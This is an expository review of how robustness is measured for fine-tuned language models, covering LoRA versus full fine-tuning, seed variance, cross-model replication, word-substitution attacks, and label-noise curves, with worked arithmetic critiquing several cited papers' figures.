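# Robustness metrics for fine-tuned language models and how often papers report them

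## Fine-tuning, accuracy and the meanings of robustness

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller dataset to make it better at a task, in a domain or in a style. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to sort clinical notes. Researchers usually judge the result by one number, the model's accuracy on test examples kept out of training. Robustness metrics measure how much that accuracy changes when something else does, such as the starting model, the training data, the source of the test text or the wording of the instruction. Many papers on fine-tuning leave out such tests, and those that include them use "robustness" to mean several different things.

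### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, called the base model. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. Each training example usually pairs an instruction with the desired response. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this kind of training, describes the standard procedure, in which the model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the desired response and training adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities.

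Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which leaves a complete new copy of the model for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, worked out what that means for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters: a hundred tuned copies would take up about 35 terabytes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids this by training only a small number of parameters. The leading PEFT method is the one Hu and colleagues proposed, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. If W is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, and x is the input to it, the output h becomes

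h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and the constant α scales the correction. Training changes only A and B. Because B starts at zero, the model is identical to the base model when training begins.

The saving comes from the shapes of the matrices, since W holds d × k numbers and A and B together hold r × (d + k). A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 holds about 151 million numbers, while the pair added at rank 4 holds about 98,000, or 0.065% of that. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to two of the matrices in each layer's attention component and cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

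Whether LoRA loses anything in return depends on the data and on what researchers measure. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an AI company's report on experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. It fell behind once the dataset exceeded what the added matrices could hold. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weights and found that the two methods produce matrices with very different structures. Both findings can be true, since two models can do equally well on one kind of data and still differ on another.

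### What one held-out score can show

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right. It is misleading when one answer is rare. If 50 of 1,000 clinical notes mention a drug reaction, a model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but finds none of the reactions. The F1 score addresses this by combining precision (P), the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall (R), the share of true cases that it finds: F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The model that always answers "no" gets an F1 of zero. For summaries and other free text, researchers often use ROUGE, which counts how many words or word sequences the model's text shares with a reference text. A good summary can therefore score badly if its wording differs from the reference.

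Test examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, and a model's score on them is its in-domain score. A high score shows that the model has done more than memorise its training set. The in-domain score also gives a fair estimate of performance on new examples of the same kind, and it helps somewhat in choosing between models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions and concluded that benchmarks may still be a reasonable way to compare models, although they overstate absolute performance.

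Held-out examples are absent from the fine-tuning data but may still have been in the base model's pretraining data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student receiving the questions before the exam.

Models with similar accuracy on a clean test set can perform very differently on other inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, which are easy for anyone who knows basic grammar, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

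The pattern seen with BERT still appears in recent work. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports six fine-tuning runs of a speech recogniser built on a language model. The runs differed only in the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their word error rates differed by 0.04 points on held-out speech from the training source and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The best run on the first test was the worst on the second. The main experiment covers one small speech model in English, so the size of the gap may be different for text.

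A single average can also hide poor performance on parts of a test set. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi examined 19 benchmarks with models from five families in *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) and found that the benchmarks differ substantially in how evenly models perform across subdomains. The overall score is less informative about any one subdomain when performance is more uneven.

### A score as a function of six choices

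We can write a reported score as a function, S = f(M, D, T, H, s, w), where M is the base model, D the training data, T the test data, s the seed and w the wording of the instruction. H stands for the hyperparameters, the settings that the experimenter chooses, such as the learning rate or the LoRA rank. A single reported accuracy is the value of this function at one point.

Mapping even part of how data and hyperparameters affect fine-tuning results takes a lot of computing. *TuneAhead* (2026) tries to predict these results before training begins. To get real results to learn from, it created over 1,300 versions of public instruction datasets, with 500 to 25,000 examples, different subject matter and up to 20% wrong labels. It paired these with various hyperparameter settings and ran LoRA training for every pair. Most of this work used one base model and one benchmark.

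The wording of the instruction is the easiest of the six to overlook. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) moved the task instruction away from the sentence the model had to classify. Across five models and two datasets, accuracy fell in all ten cases, by 6.1 to 47.1 points. Two reasoning benchmarks showed no change. Evaluation reports almost never state where the instruction was placed.

A robustness test changes one of the six and holds the rest fixed, because otherwise nobody can tell which change caused the result. In an earlier benchmark, Ginjala and colleagues found that the degree of audio compression predicted fairness between accents better than the size of the language model did, but the systems they compared also differed in architecture and training data. In their newer study, they tested every combination of three compression settings and three seeds. For the gap between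 ethnic groups, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation and compression for 8.3%; for age and gender, compression mattered far more.

Comparing fine-tuning methods with all other settings held fixed can also be unfair. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a comparison at one shared rate would handicap one of the methods for reasons largely unrelated to its merits. Researchers can avoid this by retuning the rate for each method, but they then change both the method and the learning rate, and they need to report that.

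### The general measures

Most robustness results compare a reference score S₀ with a score S₁ measured after one stated condition has changed. The absolute drop is S₀ − S₁, in points, and the relative drop is (S₀ − S₁)/S₀. A model with 92% accuracy in-domain and 81% on text from other domains has an absolute drop of 11 points and a relative drop of 11/92, or 12%. Its error rate more than doubles, from 8% to 19%, which may be the figure that matters to people who have to correct its mistakes.

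Papers do not always make clear whether a drop in accuracy is absolute, in percentage points, or relative to the original score. Kumar and Mishra (2025) allow both under the name "accuracy drop" in their survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*. A "20% drop" from 92% could thus leave 72% or 73.6%. A small drop also does not make a model good, since a model that falls from 75% to 74% can still score lower on both measurements than a model with a larger drop. Papers should therefore report both scores alongside the drop.

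Accuracy may also drop simply because the second test is harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, recommend also comparing the model with one trained on the new domain. If that second model would reach only 83% there, the model in the example is 2 points short of it, and the other 9 points of the drop reflect harder text.

With more than two conditions, researchers can report the worst-case score, which is the lowest score over a stated set of conditions. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) gives the best, worst and average results over several wordings of each task. An average alone can make a model look more robust than it is. Han and colleagues define a "generalization score" as the mean over domains. For scores of 92% and 81%, the mean is 86.5%, which does not show how much weaker the second domain is. Adding conditions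 can only lower the worst-case score or leave it unchanged, so the worst of ten wordings is not comparable to the worst of fifty.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) applies the idea to single questions and proposes, among other measures, a strict accuracy across rewordings of each one. If a question counts only when the model gets every wording right, a model that scores 80% on each of ten wordings could have a strict accuracy anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how often its errors fall on the same questions.

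The standard deviation measures the spread of scores over repeated runs. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and papers often print it after a ± sign. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports 71.8 ± 0.35 for one baseline over three runs, but its main experiment, which covers many more combinations, uses single runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) labels the formula for a standard deviation "variance". It also divides by the number of runs, whereas many statisticians would divide by one less, which gives a figure 12% larger with five runs.

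The spread helps us judge whether a drop could be due to chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and about 95% of purely random differences fall within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. Ginjala and colleagues use this threshold. If σ is half a point, a one-point gap between two methods could easily be due to chance, but the 11-point drop could not. An estimate of σ from only a few runs is rough.

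Fine-tuning runs can reach nearly the same accuracy and still produce models that answer some questions differently. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, five times, each with a different random seed. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points across runs, but two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average.

Security differs from ordinary robustness in that an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail. The usual measure for deliberate attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal, so a higher rate is worse for the model. Studies define attempts and successes differently, and the rate means little without both definitions.

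### Five kinds of robustness, and two surveys that divide them differently

"Model robustness" can mean that a fine-tuning method's gain holds on other base models, or that a single tuned model keeps its performance when its inputs are altered, for example with typing errors. A paper can demonstrate one without testing the other.

Data robustness is how little the result changes when the training data are noisy, mislabelled, scarce or differently sampled. To measure it, researchers retrain the model on each altered dataset and keep the test set the same.

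Cross-domain robustness is how well a tuned model performs, without further tuning, on test data from a source it was not tuned on.

Hyperparameter robustness is how little the result depends on the exact training settings. Researchers often examine the effect of random seeds as well, although a seed is a source of chance and no particular seed should be better in general.

Instruction-following robustness is how stable a model's performance is when the same task is worded or formatted differently. A robust model can still follow instructions poorly, because it may fail in the same way on ten versions of a request.

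These labels are not standard. Calderon and colleagues noted in 2023 that some authors used "robustness" to mean low variance, while others meant a small drop in performance on new domains. Two surveys from 2025 still classify robustness so differently that the same problem can fall under quite different headings. Kumar and Mishra, who complain that the field lacks standard definitions, list seven dimensions: adversarial attacks, data from a different distribution, reworded prompts, noisy input, consistency of outputs, fairness under stress, and robustness specific to a task such as writing code. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists only two kinds, adversarial and out-of-distribution (OOD), with evaluation as a third heading.

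| Problem | Kumar and Mishra | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts | Sensitivity to prompt variations | Adversarial robustness |
| Spelling errors in the input | Noisy or corrupted input | Adversarial robustness |
| Wrong labels in fine-tuning data | Noisy or corrupted input | OOD robustness, under PEFT |
| False statements by the model | Consistency and reliability | OOD robustness |

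Neither survey has a heading for a change of base model or learning rate. Their definitions concern how a finished model behaves when its inputs or circumstances vary, but someone choosing a fine-tuning method also wants to know whether the training would work again under slightly different conditions. The labels that the surveys share are also ambiguous. One paper might report "OOD robustness" after tuning a model on product reviews and testing it on news articles, while another might report it after counting a model's false statements. Each could cite a published survey for its usage.

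## Model robustness: other base models and altered inputs

The two meanings of "model robustness" require different experiments. Testing whether a method's gain holds on other base models requires repeating the training with each one, while testing a tuned model on altered inputs requires only new test data.

### Repeating a comparison on several base models

To test whether a gain carries over to other base models, researchers train each of several models with the new method and with a baseline, using the same training data and test set. The gain on base model m is g(m) = S_new(m) − S_baseline(m), where S is the test score. Suppose a method changes accuracy by +8, +1, −2 and −3 points on four models. The mean gain is +1 point, but accuracy falls on two of the four. A paper should therefore report the gain for every model and how many models improved. It should also report the spread between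 seeds.

A gain on one base model is weak evidence for a method because the gain may depend on that particular model. Additional models provide more evidence when they differ more from each other, so the number of model families is often more informative than the number of models. If a useless method had an even chance of coming out ahead on each of five models, and the results were independent, it would win on all five about once in 32 attempts. But five sizes from one family usually share an architecture and much of their pretraining data, so they may also share whatever quirk makes the method work.

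Computing costs lead researchers to test fewer models. *PEFT-Bench* (2025) compares seven PEFT methods on a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and so shows only how they rank on that model. The paper acknowledges that the efficiency of PEFT depends strongly on the base model's architecture. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) is broader, with over 3,000 experiments on three architectures and 22 tasks in language and vision. With well-chosen hyperparameters, plain LoRA matched or beat most of its variants, many of which presumably outscored LoRA in the papers that introduced them.

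### A ranking that changes with model size

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared eight training methods on Qwen 2.5 models of up to four sizes. Five learn from a fixed dataset. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates correct worked answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. IPO and KTO are related to DPO and also use a frozen copy, while SimPO does not. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

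| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO trails SFT by 15.7 points at 1.5B and leads it by 9.4 points at 7B. Li calls this a complete inversion, which slightly overstates the change, since IPO stays ahead of KTO at both sizes. A researcher who had tested only the three smaller models would have seen SimPO lose to SFT every time and wrongly expected the same at 7B.

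Much of the reversal comes from the format of the answers. The scores in the table count an answer only if it appears in a prescribed format. The 3B starting model scores 10.7% under that rule and 62.9% under a looser one. At 7B, SimPO scores 4.9 points higher under the strict rule than under the looser one, while SFT scores 3.9 points lower. The looser scores must therefore be about 80.9% for SimPO and 80.3% for SFT, which shrinks SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to 0.6. SimPO still catches up with SFT at 7B, but its large lead comes mostly from teaching the model to format its answers.

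Li also changed the training method with model size, using LoRA at 7B and full fine-tuning at the smaller sizes. The two methods gave similar results at 3B, where SFT reached 18.0% with LoRA and 18.4% with full fine-tuning, but Li could not run full fine-tuning at 7B. Li used the same learning rate throughout, and judging by the Thinking Machines results, it may have been too low for LoRA. This could help explain why SFT gained only 0.6 points at 7B. A software error also made most runs ignore their seeds. Li fixed it but repeated runs only at 1.5B and 3B, so the chance variation at 7B is unknown.

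### Gains from random rewards

In reinforcement learning, a gain can depend even more starkly on the base model. In this kind of fine-tuning, the model writes answers to each problem, and training makes the rewarded answers, normally the correct ones, more likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead gave rewards at random or for wrong answers, and measured accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark. Accuracy rose for Qwen base models, held steady for the instruction-tuned Qwen model and eventually fell for Llama. A paper that tested only Qwen base models could have presented random rewards as an effective training method.

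*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the Qwen result to test problems that had leaked into the pretraining data, so that training helped the model recall answers it had already seen. Part of the gain also came from a low baseline. Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each question, sharply lowered the base model's score. Training then adapted the model to the template, which raised the score to about the level the base model reached without it.

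Later work found the same split between families. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) trained three models with incorrect rewards and tested them on six benchmarks. Qwen3-8B improved substantially, while scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B stayed low. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) noted that several surprising claims about reinforcement learning rested largely on Qwen models trained on mathematics. It found that techniques such as noisy rewards helped mainly on tasks the model was already good at and failed on unfamiliar tasks, even where ordinary reinforcement learning could succeed.

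Qwen and Llama differ in design, data and training history, so comparing the two families can't show which difference matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) narrowed this down by training two checkpoints of one model, OLMo-2-7B, on identical answers with identical random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from the next stage, mid-training. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With a different set of answers, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Only the starting weights differed, so they must account for the gap. A family name and size therefore don't fully identify a base model, and papers should name the exact checkpoint.

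The choice of score also matters when researchers repeat an experiment on a new model. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) applied one simple recipe to Llama, Qwen and OLMo. The training curves looked alike for all three, but OLMo's scores on held-out problems fluctuated noisily, with no upward trend. Someone who checked only the training curve would have concluded that the recipe worked on OLMo. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that the effect of a PEFT method on safety also varies with the base model.

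### Measuring accuracy on altered inputs

Tests of altered inputs keep the tuned model fixed and change its input text. Some add random typing errors. Others use an attack, a program that searches for a small change that makes the model answer wrongly. A typical attack on a text classifier finds the words that most influence the answer and replaces them with near-synonyms until the answer changes or the program reaches a limit.

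Take 200 test items, of which the model classifies 180 correctly before the attack. The attack flips 90 of those 180 to a wrong answer. The attack success rate is 90/180, or 50%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all items that the model still gets right, 90/200 or 45%. The two are linked by a simple formula:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Here that is 90% × 50% = 45%. Replacement rate is the share of words the attack had to replace. If it replaced six words of a 40-word review, the rate for that review is 15%.

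In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used all three metrics on fine-tuned models from the T5, OPT and Llama families. On film reviews, a 3-billion-parameter T5 model and a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model had almost the same clean accuracy, 91.5% and 92.0%. Under attack, T5's accuracy fell to 32.6% and OPT's to 76.5%. The order reversed on DBpedia, a dataset with many topic categories, where the attack flipped 13% of T5's correct answers and 24% of OPT's. Even a large difference in robustness between two models can depend on the task.

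It is risky to judge a model's robustness by the replacement rate alone. A high rate suggests that a model is hard to fool, but on the film reviews the attack replaced 14% of the words for T5 and only 4% for OPT, even though T5 was much easier to fool. If the average covers only successful attacks, the two figures describe different reviews, and OPT's few flips may be on reviews where changing a word or two was enough.

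Readers can also use the formula to catch mistakes. For the largest T5 model on news articles, Yang and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 92.1%, a success rate of 15.3% and an accuracy under attack of 84.7%, but the formula gives 78.0%. The reported 84.7% appears to be 100% minus the success rate, which would count as correct the items the model got wrong before the attack.

All these metrics depend on the right answer staying the same when the input is altered. In one example from Yang and colleagues, "Fried pickles were good" becomes "Fried marinated were good" and "messed up" becomes "eventhough up". A human reader can probably still tell that the review is negative, but if the text were more garbled, a changed answer would be hard to count as an error. Having people check a sample of altered texts would show how often this happens.

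### Whether fine-tuning makes models easier to mislead

People often fine-tune a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned. Qin, Li and colleagues studied such chains on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024). They selected ten pairs, each with an earlier model and one tuned from it, and ran six attacks on four datasets, for a total of 24 attack scenarios. Averaged over these scenarios, the later model was less robust in all eight pairs of BERT-type models and more robust in both pairs of Electra models, a related design. The paper gives the average rise in attack success rate for the BERT-type pairs as 12.60 points in its introduction but 16.84 points in its results.

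Their success rate is instead the share of all altered texts that the model gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong anyway. In the example with 200 items, that makes 110 errors and a success rate of 55%, if the 20 initial errors remain errors. The difference between the two rates grows as clean accuracy falls. A model with 60% clean accuracy could show a success rate of 40% even if the attack flipped no answers.

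This matters for the largest effects in the study, increases of more than 30 points in two pairs. Judging by their names, the later model in one pair detects harassment in Spanish tweets, and the later model in the other sorts financial text by environmental, social and governance themes. All four test sets consist of English film or product reviews, with 100 items from each. A model tuned for another job could do badly on these reviews for reasons unrelated to the attack. The link to architecture is also tentative, since there were only two Electra pairs and the pairs differed in many other ways. The study is historically useful for raising the question, but its design cannot isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

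Yang and colleagues offer a closer comparison, between T5 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 with additional instruction tuning. After both were fine-tuned on film reviews, the attack succeeded more often against Flan-T5 at three of the four smaller sizes and less often at the other. For the largest size, the same figures appear under T5 in one table and under Flan-T5 in another.

Since then, researchers have followed individual models through training, though these were image classifiers. For *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 231 copies of a classifier using seven methods. They measured accuracy and robustness as often as every 50 training steps. Their attack changed pixel values by up to 1/255 of the full range, too little for a person to notice. On Caltech256, a set of photographs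 in 256 categories, several methods reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 steps. Robustness peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training.

Accuracy under attack can never exceed clean accuracy, which starts low because the classifier's parameters are untrained. This partly explains the early rise. The later fall is more interesting because clean accuracy was still rising or holding steady. Li and colleagues suggest that the model comes to rely on subtle features that predict an image's category well but that an attacker can easily disturb.

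To compare tuning methods, they plotted the accuracy and robustness of every checkpoint and kept those that no other checkpoint beat on both measures. These points form the Pareto frontier, and a larger area under it means a better trade-off. Full fine-tuning scored below the average of the seven methods on all five datasets. BitFit, which updates only the bias terms (constants that the network adds to its weighted sums), was best on the two simplest datasets, and Compacter, which adds small trainable modules, was best on the other three. LoRA beat full fine-tuning on every dataset except Caltech256, where it did worse.

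It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. An attack on an image can change pixels by tiny amounts, but an attack on text has to swap whole characters or words, so the size of the fall and the timing of the peak should not transfer. Models that generate text also do not usually start with an untrained classifier on top, so one cause of the early rise is missing. Researchers can still use the same procedure and test saved checkpoints of a language model on altered text. This would show whether the most accurate checkpoint is also the easiest to mislead, which a single measurement at the end of training cannot show.

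Li and colleagues found no such trade-off for images from other domains, such as sketches in place of photographs. Performance on these images rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, and full fine-tuning did best. Researchers who call one tuning method "more robust" therefore need to state what changed in the input.

### PEFT and full fine-tuning under perturbation

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, argue on theoretical grounds that PEFT makes models more sensitive to perturbation than full fine-tuning does. Let θ stand for the model's weights, L for its loss (a measure of its errors) and ε for a small disturbance of the weights. The loss after the disturbance is approximately

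L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + ε·∇L + ½ εᵀHε

The gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss in each direction, and the matrix H gives its curvature. Full fine-tuning can move the weights in every direction. If it reaches a minimum, the slope is zero everywhere, and a small disturbance changes the loss only through the curvature term. PEFT can move the weights in only a few directions. Training flattens the slope in those directions and leaves it unchanged in the rest. A disturbance that points partly in an untrained direction also changes the loss through the slope term, which is larger than the curvature term when ε is small.

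The argument has three gaps. The slope term is positive for some disturbances and negative for their opposites, so PEFT is worse for the least favourable disturbance but, contrary to the theorem, need not be worse for every one. The argument also assumes that full fine-tuning has reached a minimum, but researchers often stop earlier. The most important gap is that the theorem concerns disturbances to the weights, while the experiments alter the text, which leaves the weights unchanged. One could try to derive a mathematical connection between the two, but Liu and colleagues do not.

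The image study by Li and colleagues contains a simple mathematical model that supports the opposite conclusion. In the model, a classifier adds up d features, each only weakly related to the right answer, and fine-tuning updates k of its weights. To reach 99% accuracy, the strength η of each weak feature must be at least 2.33/√(k + d). Full fine-tuning updates the most weights, so it has the lowest threshold, 2.33/√(2d). It can therefore succeed by combining many very weak features, which small changes to the input can overturn. The model shows only that full fine-tuning could rely on such features, so neither theory is conclusive.

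Liu and colleagues tested their prediction on AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of language tasks with misleading changes to the text. The results with RoBERTa-base support it. Full fine-tuning averaged 36.6% and LoRA 30.9%, although LoRA had higher accuracy on unaltered text. With the larger RoBERTa-large, they report 55.4% for full fine-tuning, 54.0% for LoRA and 55.3% for prefix-tuning, a PEFT method that adds trainable vectors to the model's input. But the six task scores in the same table average 53.8% for full fine-tuning and 55.3% for prefix-tuning, so the order of these two is in doubt. At least one PEFT method beat full fine-tuning on each of the six tasks with the larger model. Comparing the best of several PEFT methods with a single alternative favors PEFT, but if PEFT were more fragile in general, it should not win this often.

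Their second benchmark, Adversarial SQuAD, adds misleading sentences to reading-comprehension passages. The score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference. Liu and colleagues emphasise the scores on altered passages, where full fine-tuning has the highest average. But sensitivity to perturbation is how far a score falls when the input is altered, so the last column below adds that drop.

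| Base model | Method | Clean | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Full | 82.3 | 70.1 | 12.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | LoRA | 77.8 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | Full | 85.7 | 74.9 | 10.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | LoRA | 82.3 | 71.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-13B | Full | 74.1 | 62.4 | 11.8 |
| OPT-13B | LoRA | 75.3 | 61.5 | 13.8 |

On RoBERTa-base, LoRA scores lower on altered passages because it was already worse on clean ones, and its score drops slightly less than that of full fine-tuning. On RoBERTa-large, the drops are nearly equal. Only OPT-13B shows a clear difference in the direction the theorem predicts, and there the gap on altered passages is less than a point. Full fine-tuning is still the better choice in all three cases for anyone who needs the most accurate model on difficult passages, but the table gives much less support to the claim that PEFT itself causes fragility.

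Other studies disagree about whether PEFT or full fine-tuning is more robust. Yang and colleagues trained three models with and without LoRA and found attack success rates within 0.4 points of each other. A 2025 master's thesis by Ajinkya More, cited in *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026), found LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning. PEFT methods also differ from one another. *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification* (2024) found that noise and missing pixels hurt a prompt-based method much more than three others, while the effect of shuffling or removing whole image patches depended little on the tuning method. The evidence does not support a general ranking of PEFT and full fine-tuning, so anyone choosing between them needs to test them on the intended base model, with the kinds of altered input it is likely to receive.

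Ordinary typing errors can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, even without an attacker. Cohen and colleagues used LoRA to tune DeBERTa-v3, a successor of BERT, on 1,000 examples of a task about how two words are related. Accuracy was 89.8% on clean text, 60.7% with deleted characters and 56.8% with swapped characters. They then tried adversarial training, which adds the most harmful small alterations to the training examples. A version aimed at character errors raised accuracy on swapped characters to 62.8% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

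In another experiment, on a small set of banking questions, Cohen and colleagues compared the benefit of adversarial training for LoRA and for full fine-tuning. Averaged over clean and altered text, LoRA gained 19.6 points and full fine-tuning gained 0.9. Adversarial training mainly helped LoRA learn the task from very few examples, rather than making it more robust. LoRA improved by 23.6 points on clean text but by only 17.1 to 18.8 points on text with replaced, deleted or swapped words, so the drop from clean to altered text grew by about five to six points.

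## Data robustness: noisy, mislabelled or scarce training data

To test data robustness, researchers make several versions of one training set, each with a controlled defect, such as wrong labels on 10%, 20% or 40% of the examples. They must use the same test set for every version, and its labels must be correct, or a right answer could count as an error. The number of training examples should also stay the same unless the defect is scarcity. Results for accidental errors are weak evidence of robustness to deliberate poisoning, because an attacker would choose the errors that do the most harm.

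### Tolerating bad data and learning from it

A model trained on bad data may still do well on clean inputs, which would show that training tolerates the defect. It may also have become better at handling inputs with the same defect. Papers often merge these two results, but showing both takes four scores. If S(a, b) is the score of a model trained on data a and tested on data b, then

cost on clean inputs = S(clean, clean) − S(altered, clean)

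gain on altered inputs = S(altered, altered) − S(clean, altered)

Wrong labels can harm a model only through its training, because the inputs it receives in use have no labels, whereas misspelled or garbled text matters both in the training data and in those inputs.

### Noise curves and the break-even point

A noise curve plots the score on clean test data against the share of training examples that are corrupted. Its slope is the number of points the score drops for every 10 percentage points of noise. The break-even point is the noise level at which the fine-tuned model does no better than the base model.

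Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, corrupted 20%, 30% and 40% of the training examples for three models. The table shows the models' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative, a task where corrupting an example means swapping its label.

| Model | Untuned | No noise | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
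| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Qwen2 loses 3.7 points over the first 20 percentage points of label noise, or about 1.9 points per 10 percentage points. Between 30% and 40% noise it loses 23.9 points, so a single slope for the whole curve would be misleading. Linear interpolation between the last two scores puts the break-even point at 30 + 10 × (81.6 − 70.0)/(81.6 − 57.7), or about 35% wrong labels.

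The other two models have no useful break-even point. Their untuned scores are close to zero, although guessing would give 50%, so they presumably did not answer in the expected format. Fine-tuning can teach the format even when many labels are wrong. Qwen2's untuned score of 70% may be too low for the same reason, in which case its true break-even point is below 35%.

On one task, Llama-2 does better with 30% wrong labels than with none. On a question-answering task, its F1 score falls from 85.7 to 52.2 at 30% noise and then rises to 73.9 at 40%. More wrong labels should not improve scores, so either chance variation is large or something went wrong in one of the runs. Li and Sen ran extra seeds for Llama-2's sentiment scores only at 40% noise.

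Li and Sen also added typing and grammar errors to the training inputs without changing the labels. At the 40% level, these errors changed scores by less than three points in either direction, apart from one outlier. They conclude that wrong labels are the most harmful kind of noise. That is probably right, but the noise levels are hard to compare, because a flipped label makes the whole example wrong, while a review with one word in ten misspelled is still readable and correctly labelled. They also suggest that typing errors in training may have made the models more robust, but the experiment cannot show this because all their tests used clean inputs.

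Studies also disagree on whether PEFT or full fine-tuning is more robust to wrong labels. Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), whom Li and Sen cite, found PEFT generally more robust at noise rates of 20% to 60%. In Li and Sen's own check on GPT-2 with 40% of labels flipped, full fine-tuning reached 75.5% and LoRA 73.9%.

### Random errors and plausible errors

Some wrong labels do more harm than others. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested this with Laya, a small model that reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. A larger language model wrote and labelled the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test items. Fine-tuning on clean labels raised accuracy from 69.4% to 86.9%.

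Khan and Misri then replaced some training labels with a wrong option chosen at random. In a further run, they made the errors plausible by always replacing a given label with the option the clean models most often confused with it.

| Wrong labels | Random errors | Plausible errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.7 | – |
| 20% | 83.5 | 79.4 |
| 40% | 78.1 | – |

At 20% noise, plausible errors lowered performance by 7.4 points and random errors by 3.4. In the fitted trend, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered it by 3.7 and 2.0 points, respectively. Even with 40% random errors, Laya kept half of its gain from fine-tuning.

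Simple arithmetic helps explain the difference. Suppose there are K options and a share p of the labels is wrong. If the errors are random, the right label keeps a share of 1 − p and each wrong option gets p/(K − 1). The right label remains the most common until p reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 92% for 12 options and 50% for two. If all the errors for one label go to the same wrong option, the limit is 50% for any number of options. The 50% limit may also partly explain why label noise did so much damage in the two-way sentiment task.

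If the fitted slope held, Laya's break-even point for plausible errors would be about 47%, but the curve is unlikely to stay straight that far. Khan and Misri trained a much simpler classifier, based on word and character counts, on the same corrupted labels. It lost 10.1 points with 20% plausible errors and 35.1 points with 40%.

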